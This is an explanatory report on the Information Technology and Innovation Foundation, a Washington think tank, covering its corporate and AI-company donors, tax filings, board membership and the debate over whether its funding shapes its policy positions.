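# The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation: corporate funding, governance and the dispute over its independence

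## What ITIF is and who pays for it

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank in Washington, D.C. that works on technology and economic policy. Robert D. Atkinson, a policy scholar, founded it in 2006 and is still its president. ITIF describes its mission as promoting policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity", and starts from the belief that innovation is "almost always a force for good". It holds that businesses, including large corporations, usually innovate most when they compete under relatively few restrictions, though it also wants government to support research, skills and key industries. It opposes most new restrictions on technology companies, including AI developers. Many of these companies fund ITIF, and critics argue that the money makes it an advocate for its donors. ITIF denies this.

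ITIF had 11 employees in 2011 and reported 47 in its most recent tax return. It describes itself as having seven policy centres but lists eight. Five cover data, clean energy, competition policy, life sciences and industrial strategy, one each covers Canada and South Korea, and the eighth, the Aegis Project, opposes foreign measures that ITIF considers harmful to American technology companies. ITIF publishes reports, holds events, testifies before legislatures and advises officials directly. It credits itself with ideas behind several US laws and programmes, including the regional innovation hubs in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip making.

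### What ITIF must disclose

ITIF has the US tax status of a charity or educational body, known as 501(c)(3). Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, such a body may not support political candidates and may do only limited lobbying. ITIF reports none. On its *Form 990* for the year to February 2018, ITIF answered "No" to the lobbying question and listed $247,214 in expenses for "staff Hill trip" activity. The label doesn't make clear whether ITIF's staff were visiting Congress or congressional staff were travelling with ITIF. Neither necessarily counts as lobbying, which for tax purposes means an attempt to influence particular legislation. Nonpartisan analysis is exempt even when it argues for a conclusion.

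US nonprofits file a tax return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. Anyone may inspect it to see what the organisation earned and spent, who its directors are and what its best-paid people make. ITIF must also complete a schedule of contributors for the IRS, but the public copy of a charity's return does not name them. The law does not require ITIF to publish a list of donors.

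Some donors face stricter disclosure rules. A nonprofit that makes grants to other organisations, as trade associations often do, reports them on the IRS's *Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024), which is open to public inspection. Companies have no equivalent form to file. If the cable industry's trade association gave ITIF $50,000, the gift would appear in the association's return, but if a cable company gave the same sum, the amount would stay private unless the company or ITIF published it.

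ITIF introduces its donor list by mentioning a seal of transparency from Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, and three stars from a charity-rating service. These provide little information about donors. Charity Navigator's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* lists accountability items such as audited accounts, an audit committee and a policy on keeping records. ITIF passes all of them except publishing its tax form on its website. Its site does host at least its 2012 and 2018 returns, and it may have failed this item because, on the 2018 return, it ticked only "upon request" as its way of making the form available.

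### The supporters list

ITIF's *Our Supporters*, as it stood in July 2026, had 61 entries, all of them donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. That was presumably fiscal 2026, which ran from March 2025 to February 2026. The list does not show how much each donor gave, and one entry is "Anonymous".

Sorted by main business, the entries fall out like this:

| Type | Entries | Names |
|---|---|---|
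| Technology and AI companies | 15 | Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Autodesk, Boston Dynamics, Cisco, Coupang, D-Wave, Meta, Microsoft, NEC America, SpaceX, Uber |
| Drug and diagnostics companies | 11 | Amgen, Astellas, Eli Lilly, Genentech, Gilead, GRAIL, Johnson & Johnson Innovative Medicine, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Vertex |
| Trade associations | 9 | Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Association of American Railroads, CTA (consumer electronics), CTIA (wireless), ITIC (technology), Motion Picture Association, NCTA (cable), PhRMA (drugs), Semiconductor Industry Association |
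| Chip makers | 7 | Infineon, Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Samsung, Texas Instruments, TSMC |
| Telecoms and cable companies | 5 | AT&T, Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile, Verizon |
| Family and charitable foundations | 5 | Bauer, Bockus Brown, Nichols, Smith Richardson, Winkler |
| Other companies | 5 | Boeing, Norfolk Southern, Pitney Bowes, Visa, Walmart |
| Media companies | 3 | NBCUniversal, Universal Music, Walt Disney |
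| Anonymous | 1 | |

A few of these could go in other categories. Samsung sells phones as well as chips, and SpaceX sells internet access. However they are grouped, 46 entries are companies and nine are trade associations, so business makes up nine-tenths of the list.

Most of the big American AI companies are on ITIF's donor list. It includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which all build AI models; NVIDIA, which makes the chips that much of the industry runs on; and SpaceX, which has an AI division. OpenAI is the most obvious omission. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers are also missing. A company that isn't listed may still have given $10,000 or less, or be the anonymous donor.

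Some companies may also have given through a trade association. The donor listed as "ITIC" is the Information Technology Industry Council, usually known as ITI, which is separate from ITIF. Its members have included Amazon and Facebook (now Meta), both of which also support ITIF directly. Comcast and NBCUniversal are listed separately, although Comcast owns NBCUniversal. Counting names is therefore a poor way to measure an industry's weight among the donors, which requires knowing how much each gave.

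### Income and spending

ITIF's latest tax return covers fiscal 2025, and Atkinson signed it on 14 January 2026. The figures for that year come from Civic Intelligence's *Information Technology and Innovation*, which presents IRS data. Its totals for fiscal 2018 and its spending figure for 2012 match ITIF's original returns to the dollar. ITIF signed its fiscal 2024 return on 14 January 2025, so the fiscal 2026 return will probably follow in January 2027.

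| Fiscal year | Revenue | Of which contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $3,407,433 | $3,375,308 | $2,478,385 |
| 2014 | $3,665,957 | $3,468,276 | $3,198,863 |
| 2018 | $3,741,819 | $3,490,380 | $3,895,769 |
| 2022 | $8,254,891 | $8,113,433 | $5,261,125 |
| 2024 | $6,645,853 | $6,351,275 | $6,758,692 |
| 2025 | $5,804,772 | $5,250,562 | $6,925,232 |

The revenue and contributions for 2012 are from ITIF's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2012). Income was flat for most of the 2010s, then more than doubled between fiscal 2018 and its peak in 2022. The peak figure is from an amended return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, in which ITIF raised the contributions it had first reported. Contributions have fallen by about a third since 2022. Spending jumped to $7.5 million in fiscal 2023, dropped to $6.8 million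 the next year and was $6.9 million in 2025, about a third higher than in 2022. In fiscal 2025 ITIF spent $1.12 million more than it took in. More than two-thirds of its spending, $4.8 million, went on pay and benefits.

Contributions made up between 90% and 99% of revenue in every year in the table. In 2025, most of the rest was investment income ($456,561). ITIF sells very little. In fiscal 2018, its only programme income was $37,500 from a retreat.

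ITIF depends on gifts, but its net assets give it some protection against losing donors. At the end of fiscal 2025 they stood at $8.6 million, enough for about fifteen months at that year's rate of spending. Donors had restricted the use of only $200,000 of that, though this figure excludes restricted gifts that ITIF received and spent within the year. ITIF could lose any one donor of ordinary size without an immediate crisis, but it could not sustain the loss of many for long.

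ITIF has also paid one of its donors, ITI, for services. It paid ITI $132,000 for personnel and shared office services in fiscal 2025, and recorded $148,133 as "ITI overhead" in fiscal 2018. Because these payments were for services, they can't simply be subtracted from ITI's gifts, but they mean that the two organisations have had a working relationship as well as a charitable one.

### Gifts of known size

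The best figures for individual donors are more than a decade old. In 2017 the technology site Gizmodo used the tax filings of four trade associations to add up what they had given ITIF in the tax years 2011 to 2014. CTIA gave $235,000, NCTA $220,000, ITI $199,015, and the Motion Picture Association of America, as it was then called, $174,000. The total was $828,015, or about $207,000 a year, roughly 6% of ITIF's revenue at the time.

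All four are on the current list of supporters that give more than $10,000. Their average gifts in those years ran from $43,500 to $58,750, four to six times that threshold. If those gifts are at all typical, supporters give far more than the threshold suggests. This is weak evidence, though, because trade associations may give more or less than companies do, and ITIF's budget has grown considerably since then.

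Foundations also publish their grants. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2020) records a grant of $100,000 over two years for general operating costs, and in part to help ITIF hire a fellow in cybersecurity and technology policy. The foundation's 2017 entry of the same title records an earlier one-year grant of $60,000. Hewlett is not on the current list. Neither grant was large for ITIF. The later one, at $50,000 a year, was less than 1% of its revenue in fiscal 2022.

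ITIF has done some research with funding from government agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US Agency for International Development and, in 2010, the Election Assistance Commission, which paid for work on making voting accessible to injured service members. In its tax returns for fiscal 2018, 2022, 2024 and 2025, ITIF reported that all its contributions came from donors other than governments.

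Impala's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, an entry in a commercial database of nonprofits, lists ITIF's largest grant in 2024 as more than $515,000, nearly 8% of its revenue for fiscal 2024. Impala does not publicly name that donor, but it names three organisations that made grants in 2025: PhRMA, NCTA and Charities Aid Foundation America. The last of these passes on other people's gifts, so its name may not reveal where the money came from. Impala's figures need checking against the donors' own returns before anyone relies on them.

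Companies make up three-quarters of the supporters list, but every dollar amount above comes from a nonprofit donor, as expected under the filing rules. Google has included ITIF among the organisations it gives to, but Gizmodo reported no sum. For Cisco and IBM, Gizmodo could cite only a 2007 New York Times report that they had donated.

### How little the list reveals

If each of the 61 listed supporters gave exactly $10,000, their gifts would total $610,000, or 10.5% of ITIF's revenue and 11.6% of its contributions in fiscal 2025, the latest year with figures. The list doesn't show how much of the other $4.6 million in contributions came from larger gifts by these supporters and how much came from donors who gave too little to be listed.

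The same arithmetic works for a single industry. Take the seven companies Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. At the very least they gave $70,000 between them, just over 1% of contributions. At the other extreme, the remaining 54 supporters gave $10,000 each and the seven gave everything else:

$5,250,562 − (54 × $10,000) = $4,710,562

That is 90% of contributions. Both extremes are absurd but consistent with the list. For the eleven drug and diagnostics companies, the range is 2% to 90%, so the list alone does not even show whether they give ITIF more than technology companies do.

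ITIF told Gizmodo that no supporter provides more than a single-digit percentage of its budget. If that is still true, the seven companies together provide less than 70%. ITIF's 2018 return gives a firmer limit on any one donor's share. To qualify as a publicly supported charity, ITIF had to show that it did not depend too heavily on a few large donors over a five-year period. The test adds up the amounts by which each donor's five-year total exceeds 2% of ITIF's total support for the period. Governments and other publicly supported charities are exempt.

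In fiscal 2014 to 2018 total support was $17,881,916, so the 2% line stood at $357,638. The excesses came to $1,824,590. They could not all be zero, so at least one donor gave more than $357,638 over the five years, or about $71,500 a year. And if a single donor was responsible for the entire excess, that donor gave

$357,638 + $1,824,590 = $2,182,228

which is 12.2% of the total. No donor subject to the test can have given a larger share than that over the period. If two or more donors were above the line, which seems likelier, the biggest share was smaller. So ITIF was not living off one company in those years. The calculation does not identify the large donors, however, and it stops in February 2018, before ITIF's income doubled and before the rise of Anthropic and the other AI companies now on its list.

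## Who governs ITIF

A board of directors governs ITIF. At the end of February 2025, the board had 24 voting members: ITIF's president and 23 outside directors, whom ITIF does not pay. ITIF has no members or shareholders, and nobody outside the board can appoint a director or veto a board decision. Presumably the directors choose their own successors, as is common in US charities. A company that gives ITIF money gets no legal right to a board seat.

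Civic Intelligence confusingly lists "Key decisions subject to board approval: No" for ITIF. The question on Form 990 is actually whether any decisions need approval from people other than the board. ITIF also answered "No" in its fiscal 2018 return, which includes the question's full wording.

In both returns, ITIF reported that each outside director worked an average of one hour a week. The figure is probably nominal, since it is the same for everyone, including the co-chairs, but it is consistent with a board that supervises ITIF and leaves the daily work to staff.

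### What "independent" means

ITIF reports nearly all of its directors as independent.

| Fiscal year | Voting members | Counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | 26 |
| 2022 | 26 | 25 |
| 2024 | 27 | 26 |
| 2025 | 24 | 23 |

Atkinson must be the exception each year, because he was a voting member and, as president, a paid employee. The other voting members therefore counted as independent, including directors who worked for donors.

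The tax definition of an independent director is narrow. Under the IRS's instructions for Form 990, independent directors must meet three main conditions throughout the year: the organisation did not pay them as officers or employees, it did not pay them more than $10,000 as contractors, and neither they nor their relatives took part in a transaction with it that belongs on the form's schedule of insider dealings. The instructions add that directors do not lose their independence merely by being donors, however much they give.

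The test is meant to identify insiders who profit from a charity, so it covers money the charity pays a director but not money the director's employer gives the charity. Allen Thompson, for example, was on the board in fiscal 2022 and 2024. According to ITIF's profile page *Allen Thompson*, he ran Intel's Washington office, managed 12 government affairs and policy specialists, and worked mainly on advancing Intel's positions with federal and state officials. Intel supports ITIF, but Thompson was still an independent director for tax purposes because ITIF wasn't paying him. The figure of 25 out of 26 is therefore good evidence that directors were not on ITIF's payroll, but it doesn't measure their ties to donors.

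### Who sits on the board

The latest board list is in the fiscal 2025 return. The returns for fiscal 2018, 2022 and 2024 show roughly when each outside director joined.

| First listed in the return for | Outside directors still on the board in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chris Caine, Jeff Eisenach, Philip English, Tom Galvin, David Gross, Shannon Kellogg, Blair Levin, Dorothy Robyn |
| 2022 | Peter Cleveland, Vonya McCann, Lori Moylan, Jason Oxman, Laurie Self, Carroll Thomas |
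| 2024 | Jesse Blumenthal, Michael Brown, Khalil Gharbieh, Ron Kind, Andy Wychoff |
| 2025 | Anupam Chander, Liza Getsinger, Ann Mettler, Michael O'Rielly |

Form 990 does not require nonprofits to list their directors' employers, so the return alone can't show how many directors work for donors. In 2019 the board included executives of Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm, as well as the head of ITI. Other directors came from universities, law firms, the Brookings Institution (a think tank) and the Natural Resources Defense Council (an environmental group). The six companies and ITI accounted for at least seven seats, about a quarter of the board if it was the same size as in fiscal 2018. All except Oracle are on the current supporters list.

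Only eight of the 26 outside directors from fiscal 2018 remained on the board in fiscal 2025, but the board still had links to donors. Oxman, the treasurer, heads ITI. Kellogg was the Amazon executive on the 2019 board. Getsinger works for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, funds ITIF. According to ITIF's *Liza Getsinger*, she leads Google's engagement with many think tanks and advocacy groups. Because ITIF is itself a think tank, her job and her board seat are unusually closely related. Her profile does not indicate whether she has any say over Google's gifts. Before joining Google, she spent nearly a decade at the Urban Institute, another think tank, where her duties included managing its board of trustees.

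Other directors may also work for donors, so these three are a minimum. But a company can remain a supporter after its employee leaves the board. Thompson had left by the fiscal 2025 return, and Intel was still on ITIF's supporters list in July 2026. That list has 61 entries and the board has 23 outside directors, so most donors can't have an employee on it.

### Co-chairs and honorary co-chairs

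Former US Representatives Philip English, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Kind, a Wisconsin Democrat, lead the board. When English became co-chair, ITIF (2013) announced that he would help lead "strategic planning, organizational and development activities". At a nonprofit, "development" usually means fundraising, and if it does here, the people who help set ITIF's direction also help raise its money.

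Both co-chairs have worked for Washington law firms. English was a senior government relations adviser at Arent Fox, where he helped clients with tax, trade and energy matters, according to ITIF's *Philip English*. Kind is a senior strategic adviser in Arnold & Porter's legislative and public policy practice, according to ITIF's *Ron Kind*. Neither firm is on the supporters list. Their clients may be, but ITIF's returns would not show that.

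Kind became co-chair in November 2023, replacing Susan Davis, a former Democratic congresswoman from California who had joined the board in 2021. Kind had been an honorary co-chair from 2010 to 2013, while he was still in Congress. When ITIF announced his appointment, it credited him with helping to pass the 2022 CHIPS Act, which ITIF says adopted its proposals for regional innovation hubs.

The honorary co-chairs are sitting legislators. ITIF (2015) announced that Senator Chris Coons would succeed Senator Mark Warner, a fellow Democrat, as one of four honorary co-chairs, alongside the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Darrell Issa and the Democrat Anna Eshoo. Coons later served with Senator Todd Young and Representatives Susan Brooks and Suzan DelBene. The fiscal 2018 return lists none of the four co-chairs from 2015 as directors, so the title does not seem to carry a vote.

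The role of honorary co-chairs is vague. When ITIF announced the later group, it spoke of "guidance and support from champions in Congress". Brooks said she looked forward to working together to advance policies such as rural broadband and 5G. This suggests a political alliance more than a governing role, and it matters mainly for ITIF's access to Congress. It is not clear who holds the title now. In July 2026, ITIF's "About" page quoted praise from Coons, Young, DelBene and Issa without calling any of them honorary co-chairs.

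### The change of president

Daniel Castro succeeded Atkinson as ITIF's president on 4 May 2026. ITIF had announced that Atkinson would retire at the end of April, after two decades in charge, and that the board had chosen Castro unanimously.

Castro joined ITIF in 2007, the year after Atkinson founded it. Before his promotion he was a vice president, led work on internet policy and AI, and directed ITIF's data policy centre, the Center for Data Innovation. The board chose someone who had spent almost 20 years helping to form ITIF's positions, so there is little reason to expect a change of direction. When he took office, ITIF said it would remain at the centre of debates on AI, clean energy and emerging technologies.

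Neither announcement mentions a continuing role for Atkinson or what happened to his board seat. Castro was an officer in fiscal 2025 but not a voting member of the board. The fiscal 2027 tax return will be the first to cover the period after the handover, and ITIF will probably file it in January 2028 if it keeps to its usual timing.

Several pages, including Wikipedia's, still show the old leadership. ITIF's own About page still listed Atkinson as president in July 2026. In June 2026, ITIF's staff list did not include Atkinson but still showed Castro's old title.

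### The link with ITI

All four returns list ITI's head on ITIF's board. In fiscal 2018 that was Dean Garfield. Oxman succeeded him at ITI in 2019, and was on ITIF's board by fiscal 2022 and its treasurer by fiscal 2024. ITI has no legal right to a seat, but it seems to have kept one through a change of leader.

The two organisations also share an office at Suite 600, 700 K Street NW, according to the data behind the fiscal 2025 return. (Civic Intelligence's summary table lists ITI in Silver Spring, Maryland, but that address belongs to another contractor.) ITIF paid ITI $132,000 in fiscal 2025, about 2% of its spending, partly for the shared space.

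It is harder to tell whether the arrangement continued without a break after fiscal 2018, when ITIF listed $148,133 as "ITI overhead". Form 990 requires details only of contractors paid more than $100,000. Civic Intelligence shows none for fiscal 2022 and one, a consultant, for fiscal 2024. ITIF may have paid ITI less in those years, or recorded the cost under another heading, such as rent. The fiscal 2024 return has an expense line called "ITIF overhead", which may be the same item as "ITI overhead", but the amount is unclear.

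The payments also raise a question about Garfield's independence. On its fiscal 2018 return, ITIF answered "No" to the question of whether it had done business with any entity of which one of its directors was an officer, although Garfield ran ITI and the same return listed the overhead. The answer may have been correct, because the question has thresholds and exceptions, and "ITI overhead" does not establish who received the money. But if ITIF had reported a transaction with ITI, Garfield could not have counted as independent. The question on the newer form covers only entities that insiders control at 35% or more. The salaried head of a trade association would not normally control it to that degree, so Oxman can be independent for tax purposes even though ITIF buys services from the organisation he runs.

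### Conflicts of interest and pay

ITIF has a written conflict-of-interest policy and requires its directors, officers and key employees to disclose interests that could cause a conflict. Every year it sends them a copy of the policy and reminds them to report any conflicts. In its fiscal 2018 return, ITIF reported that it monitored and enforced the policy. Its explanation in later returns covers only the yearly copy and reminder, not what happens after someone reports a conflict. It is also unclear what counts as a conflict. Policies of this kind usually deal with contracts and personal gain, so a director whose employer would benefit from an ITIF report might have nothing to declare.

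The independent directors review and approve the president's pay each year, most recently at a board meeting in spring 2025. Atkinson's total pay was $648,759 in the fiscal 2025 return. In the fiscal 2022 return it was $1,216,930, including $473,486 in base pay. ITIF does not use this process for its other officers, though in the 2022 return vice president Castro received $847,288 and vice president Stephen Ezell received $687,729.

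The pay review guards against the president taking too much of ITIF's money, but it does not limit donors' influence over the president. If "independent" has its tax meaning here, directors who work for Google, Amazon or ITI can vote on the president's pay as well as on who holds the job. The returns contain no evidence that any of them has used this power to change ITIF's views, but a president would have reason to keep them content.

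Financial oversight became stricter in fiscal 2025. ITIF reported that it had audited accounts and an audit committee, and that it had given the board its tax return before filing. In fiscal 2024 it had reported neither an audit nor a board review of the return.

### The board's part in research

None of this shows whether directors help choose research topics or approve reports before publication, and Form 990 does not require that information. ITIF says it has an internal code of ethics that includes "editorial independence", but its About page does not describe what the board may or may not do with research.

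ITIF's board and research staff overlap somewhat. Atkinson was both a voting director and the head of the research team. Dorothy Robyn, listed as a director in the latest return, was on ITIF's staff list in June 2026 as a nonresident senior fellow. Neither case involves a donor's employee editing a report.

The board could also affect research without reviewing it, by choosing the president or by shaping the strategic plan that English was appointed to help lead. ITIF reports that it keeps records of board and committee meetings, which might show how far directors involve themselves in research beyond this, but US law does not require a charity to publish them. ITIF says it gives copies of its governing documents to members of the public who ask, and these should at least set out the board's formal powers.

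## The charge that ITIF follows its donors, and ITIF's answer

Critics of ITIF object that large technology companies give it money, that it takes their side in disputes that matter a great deal to them, and that it presents its views to lawmakers and reporters as independent research. An argument against a privacy law sounds more neutral coming from a think tank than from a company with an obvious interest. Jeff Chester, who heads a privacy group that takes no corporate money, told The Intercept (2019) that the technology industry's gifts to privacy think tanks were "basically lobbying dollars" and that the recipients should return them. He was talking about such groups in general, and the article does not mention ITIF, but other critics have made the charge against ITIF by name.

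### The disputes behind the charge

In February 2017, ITIF published a study of how the press covers technology, co-written by Daniel Castro, now ITIF's president. ITIF analysed 250 articles published between 1986 and 2013 in three leading American newspapers and found that coverage had become more negative since the mid-1990s. It blamed a growing number of advocacy groups, "attention-seeking scholars" and news outlets that earn money from page views, and argued that technology had not become more dangerous.

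Gizmodo responded by adding up what trade associations had given ITIF, and found ITIF positions that matched the donors' interests. The cable industry's association, for example, opposed broadband networks run by local governments, and ITIF had recently criticised "broadband populists" who wanted them. The match is closer here than in the press study, because a known donor had a direct stake in the outcome. The writer admitted that the funding might mean nothing, but complained that many articles quote ITIF without mentioning the funding.

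ITIF drew sharper criticism over privacy law. In January 2019, it proposed what it called a "grand bargain", a single federal law that would override state privacy laws and replace the federal laws for particular sectors. Castro argued that only a rewrite could simplify the rules. ITIF's website carries the headline of a hostile news story about the plan, *Democrats Aren't Buying a Proposal for Big Tech to Write Its Own Privacy Rules* (2019). *A Grand (One Sided) Bargain*, a post on a University of North Carolina law journal's site, described ITIF as "composed of tech industry giants". The post mistook ITIF's donors for members, which ITIF does not have.

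That October, Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, criticised ITIF in The American Prospect for supporting a privacy bill (*Moderate Democrats Back a Privacy Bill, Minus the Privacy*, 2019). The bill would have required companies to get users' consent before collecting data, but it would also have overridden state laws, including a stricter one in California. Its sponsor was Representative Suzan DelBene, a former Microsoft executive and an honorary co-chair of ITIF. Her press release quoted endorsements from Castro and a software trade group. Moran also wrote that ITIF "doesn't disclose funding sources". ITIF was listing supporters by 2021.

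The groups in The Intercept's article split by funding. Three industry-funded think tanks wanted federal law to override state privacy laws, while the four groups it named as signing a letter against this took no corporate money. But funding does not always predict a group's position. Eric Null, who criticized ITIF's plan, worked at New America, a think tank that had received millions of dollars from Google. He said the plan would leave people to track down the companies that held their data.

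In June 2021, ITIF and 12 other groups wrote to the House Judiciary Committee opposing two antitrust bills. One would have stopped dominant platforms from favouring their own products. The other would have stopped platforms worth at least $600 billion and with at least 50 million monthly US users from owning businesses that compete with companies that use those platforms. The groups wrote that the bills would "dramatically degrade" popular services from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* reported that the groups did not mention their funding, and found Amazon, Facebook and Google on ITIF's list of supporters.

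Gizmodo claimed that the affected companies funded every signatory in some way. The claim holds for ITIF, but Gizmodo's own list doesn't quite support it for all the signatories, since it shows no direct link for one group and only telecoms money for another. A reader in Congress would expect trade and lobbying groups, which made up about half of the signatories, to speak for companies, but might not expect ITIF to do so.

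The most recent major criticism comes from SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies. *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook* (Silva and Norigami, 2026), which introduces SOMO's series on technology lobbying, lists "create an echo chamber" among the industry's strategies. *Innovation or irrelevance*, the part of the series on Europe, places ITIF in that echo chamber. It cites ITIF's August 2022 complaint that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, favoured "precaution over innovation". The European Parliament and the Council had approved the law by then, so the complaint came too late to change the text. SOMO also cites an estimate by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

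### Donor influence and donor selection

Critics often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that donors dictate ITIF's conclusions, and the second is that ITIF avoids offending its donors without being told to. Both would be donor influence, because the money would change what ITIF says. The third is donor selection, meaning that companies fund ITIF because it already agrees with them. In that case, the money would help ITIF's views reach more people without changing them.

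Research on other think tanks suggests that funders rarely dictate their work outright. Benoît Pelopidas, a nuclear policy scholar in Paris, and Kjølv Egeland studied 45 leading think tanks that work on nuclear weapons policy, tracing their funding and interviewing staff and funders. All 45 took some money from sources with a stake in that policy. In *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), a panel discussion held by the Quincy Institute, a Washington foreign policy think tank, Pelopidas said that direct censorship was very rare but self-censorship was widespread.

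Pelopidas and Egeland also found what they call perspective filtering, in which funders' expectations lead a think tank to hire people who already agree with the funders. It resembles donor selection in that every analyst sincerely believes what they write, but it is a form of influence because without the money the think tank would have hired different people and published different work. Their study did not cover technology policy, so it can't show that perspective filtering happens at ITIF. It does suggest that an absence of orders from donors would not rule out influence.

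### Pressure from donors: the New America case

The best-known allegation of donor pressure on a technology policy team concerns New America, which in 2017 parted with Barry Lynn, the head of its work on monopolies. Google and Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America millions of dollars. That June, Lynn published a post praising the European Commission for fining Google $2.7 billion under antitrust law. *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* (Hackett, 2017) summarises the New York Times's account, in which Schmidt allegedly complained to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, who later told Lynn by email that New America and his group would "part ways". Slaughter wrote that the decision was "in no way based on the content" of Lynn's work, but also accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole".

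Slaughter called the claim that Google had lobbied for the group's removal "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's repeated refusal to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality. Google said it respected the independence of the groups it supported and would continue to fund New America. New America's managing editor, Fuzz Hogan, denied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *After Think Tank Turmoil, Experts Weigh In* that any funder had suggested firing Lynn or withdrawing money over the team's work.

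The allegation about New America is disputed but specific, involving an article that a donor disliked, a complaint, an email and a departure. None of the critics discussed here reports anything similar at ITIF, such as an analyst who lost a job for offending a donor, or a report that ITIF withdrew or changed at a donor's request. This is a limited point in ITIF's favour. New America employed a prominent critic of one of its main donors, but such conflicts may never arise at a think tank whose staff generally agree with its donors.

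ITIF denies that donors dictate its conclusions. In 2017 its spokesperson told Gizmodo that donors "have no say in our policy analysis or editorial process", and compared ITIF to a newsroom with a firewall between advertising and editorial. The comparison was odd, because a day earlier ITIF had published its study arguing that the need for page views encouraged newspapers to run alarming stories. If that is right, a firewall can stop advertisers from giving orders without stopping editors from thinking about revenue. ITIF's firewall is also incomplete, because employees of donors sit on the board that chooses its president.

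### Caution without pressure

Self-censorship is much harder to detect than a dismissal, because an analyst who drops a topic to avoid annoying a donor is unlikely to leave a record.

ITIF's main protection against donor influence is its spread of donors. It said in 2017 that none gave more than a single-digit share of its budget. By contrast, a fifth of the think tanks in a survey of 297 across 95 countries relied on a single donor for at least 80% of their funding, Estefanía Terán Valdez of the research and advisory group On Think Tanks told the Quincy Institute panel. She also said that the terms of funding matter more than its source, because general funding leaves a think tank freer than short project grants do. ITIF may do well on this measure too, since donors had restricted little of the money it held at the end of fiscal 2025.

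But the single-digit limit protects ITIF only from donors acting separately. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all had reason to oppose the 2021 antitrust bills. Together they could have provided almost half of ITIF's budget without any of them reaching 10%, though their actual share is unknown. An analyst thinking of supporting the bills would have had to consider how several donors would react.

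ITIF also told SOMO that it had criticised major technology companies and backed reforms they did not want. This is a better answer than a statement about budget shares because outsiders can check it. How much it proves depends on the examples, since a think tank could criticise its donors over minor matters and avoid the issues that matter most to them.

### Money for views already held

SOMO accepts that each think tank may believe its own analysis, but argues that companies choose to fund these groups because the analysis will usually support the companies. Amazon came close to saying this when the New York Times asked about its $15,000 gift to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank that also signed the 2021 letter. Amazon said the gift was meant to "help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests". Amazon also funds ITIF, though the remark was not about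 ITIF.

ITIF's published principles would make it an attractive choice for such donors. ITIF believes that policy "should almost always err on the side of spurring innovation" and that regulation should be "size-neutral". Anyone who accepts this has a reason to oppose a bill that applies only to companies worth $600 billion or more, whether or not those companies fund ITIF. ITIF also considers policies "almost always harmful" if they put individual interests, including those of consumers, above the wider public interest, which helps explain its position on privacy.

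The principles don't show whether ITIF's views or its funding came first. According to Moran's article, Robert Atkinson worked on broadband, online commerce and privacy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to pro-business Democrats, before founding ITIF. Moran meant this as evidence of ITIF's political connections, but it also suggests that Atkinson had much of ITIF's agenda before ITIF had any donors. This fits the view that donors chose ITIF for its positions better than the view that they shaped those positions.

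In its reply to SOMO, ITIF called the attempt to link its funding to a lack of independence "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and an ad hominem attack. It denied that it would have reached different conclusions without technology companies' money. This denial addresses the charge of influence but not the charge of selection, which assumes that ITIF would have reached the same conclusions without the money.

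ITIF is right that a list of donors can't refute an argument, and SOMO never examines how the Center for Data Innovation arrived at its €31 billion figure. But ITIF has itself attributed its opponents' views to their incentives, as in its study of the press. Michael Hartmann, a philanthropy researcher who spent almost 20 years at a grant-making foundation, offered the Quincy panel a sensible rule borrowed from the law of evidence, that a think tank's funding is relevant to judging its work but not decisive.

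The complaint that corporate money amplifies ITIF's views is more about how widely those views are heard than about whether ITIF is honest. Groups that criticise technology companies need donors too, but they have far less to spend. SOMO says that five of the biggest technology companies spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025. ITIF is a small part of this effort, and SOMO does not try to measure how much difference it made.

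### Safeguards at other institutes

The World Economic Forum's profile of ITIF describes the "editorial independence" in ITIF's internal code of ethics as "independence from external direction or bias." Neither ITIF's website nor the profile includes the code, so outsiders can't tell what analysts should do if a donor asks to see a draft, or whether ITIF refuses gifts with conditions.

Some other institutes publish their rules. CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, says in *Independence of research* that no corporate donor may provide more than 2.5% of CEPS's annual income. Its research contracts may not set findings or recommendations in advance, and its research staff must declare significant outside activities and related pay every year. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US charity like ITIF, commits in its *Intellectual Independence Policy* to keeping donors from controlling sponsored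 work.

The CEPS limit of 2.5% per company is much stricter than ITIF's single-digit figure. At ITIF's fiscal 2025 income, it would cap each company at about $145,000, while a share just under 10% would allow about $580,000. The five companies named in the 2021 letter could together provide at most 12.5% of the budget, compared with almost half if each gave just under 10%. But 40 companies giving 2.5% each could still fund the entire budget, so the limit does not prevent dependence on business as a whole.

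Under its *Research independence and integrity policies*, Brookings, one of Washington's largest think tanks, takes no positions as an institution and gives scholars the final word on their own work. CEPS has no institutional position either. ITIF does have one, with a common set of principles, and it signed the 2021 letter in its own name. This makes ITIF more useful to donors who like its position, because they can expect most of its work to support that position. It also makes it easier for readers to know where ITIF stands.

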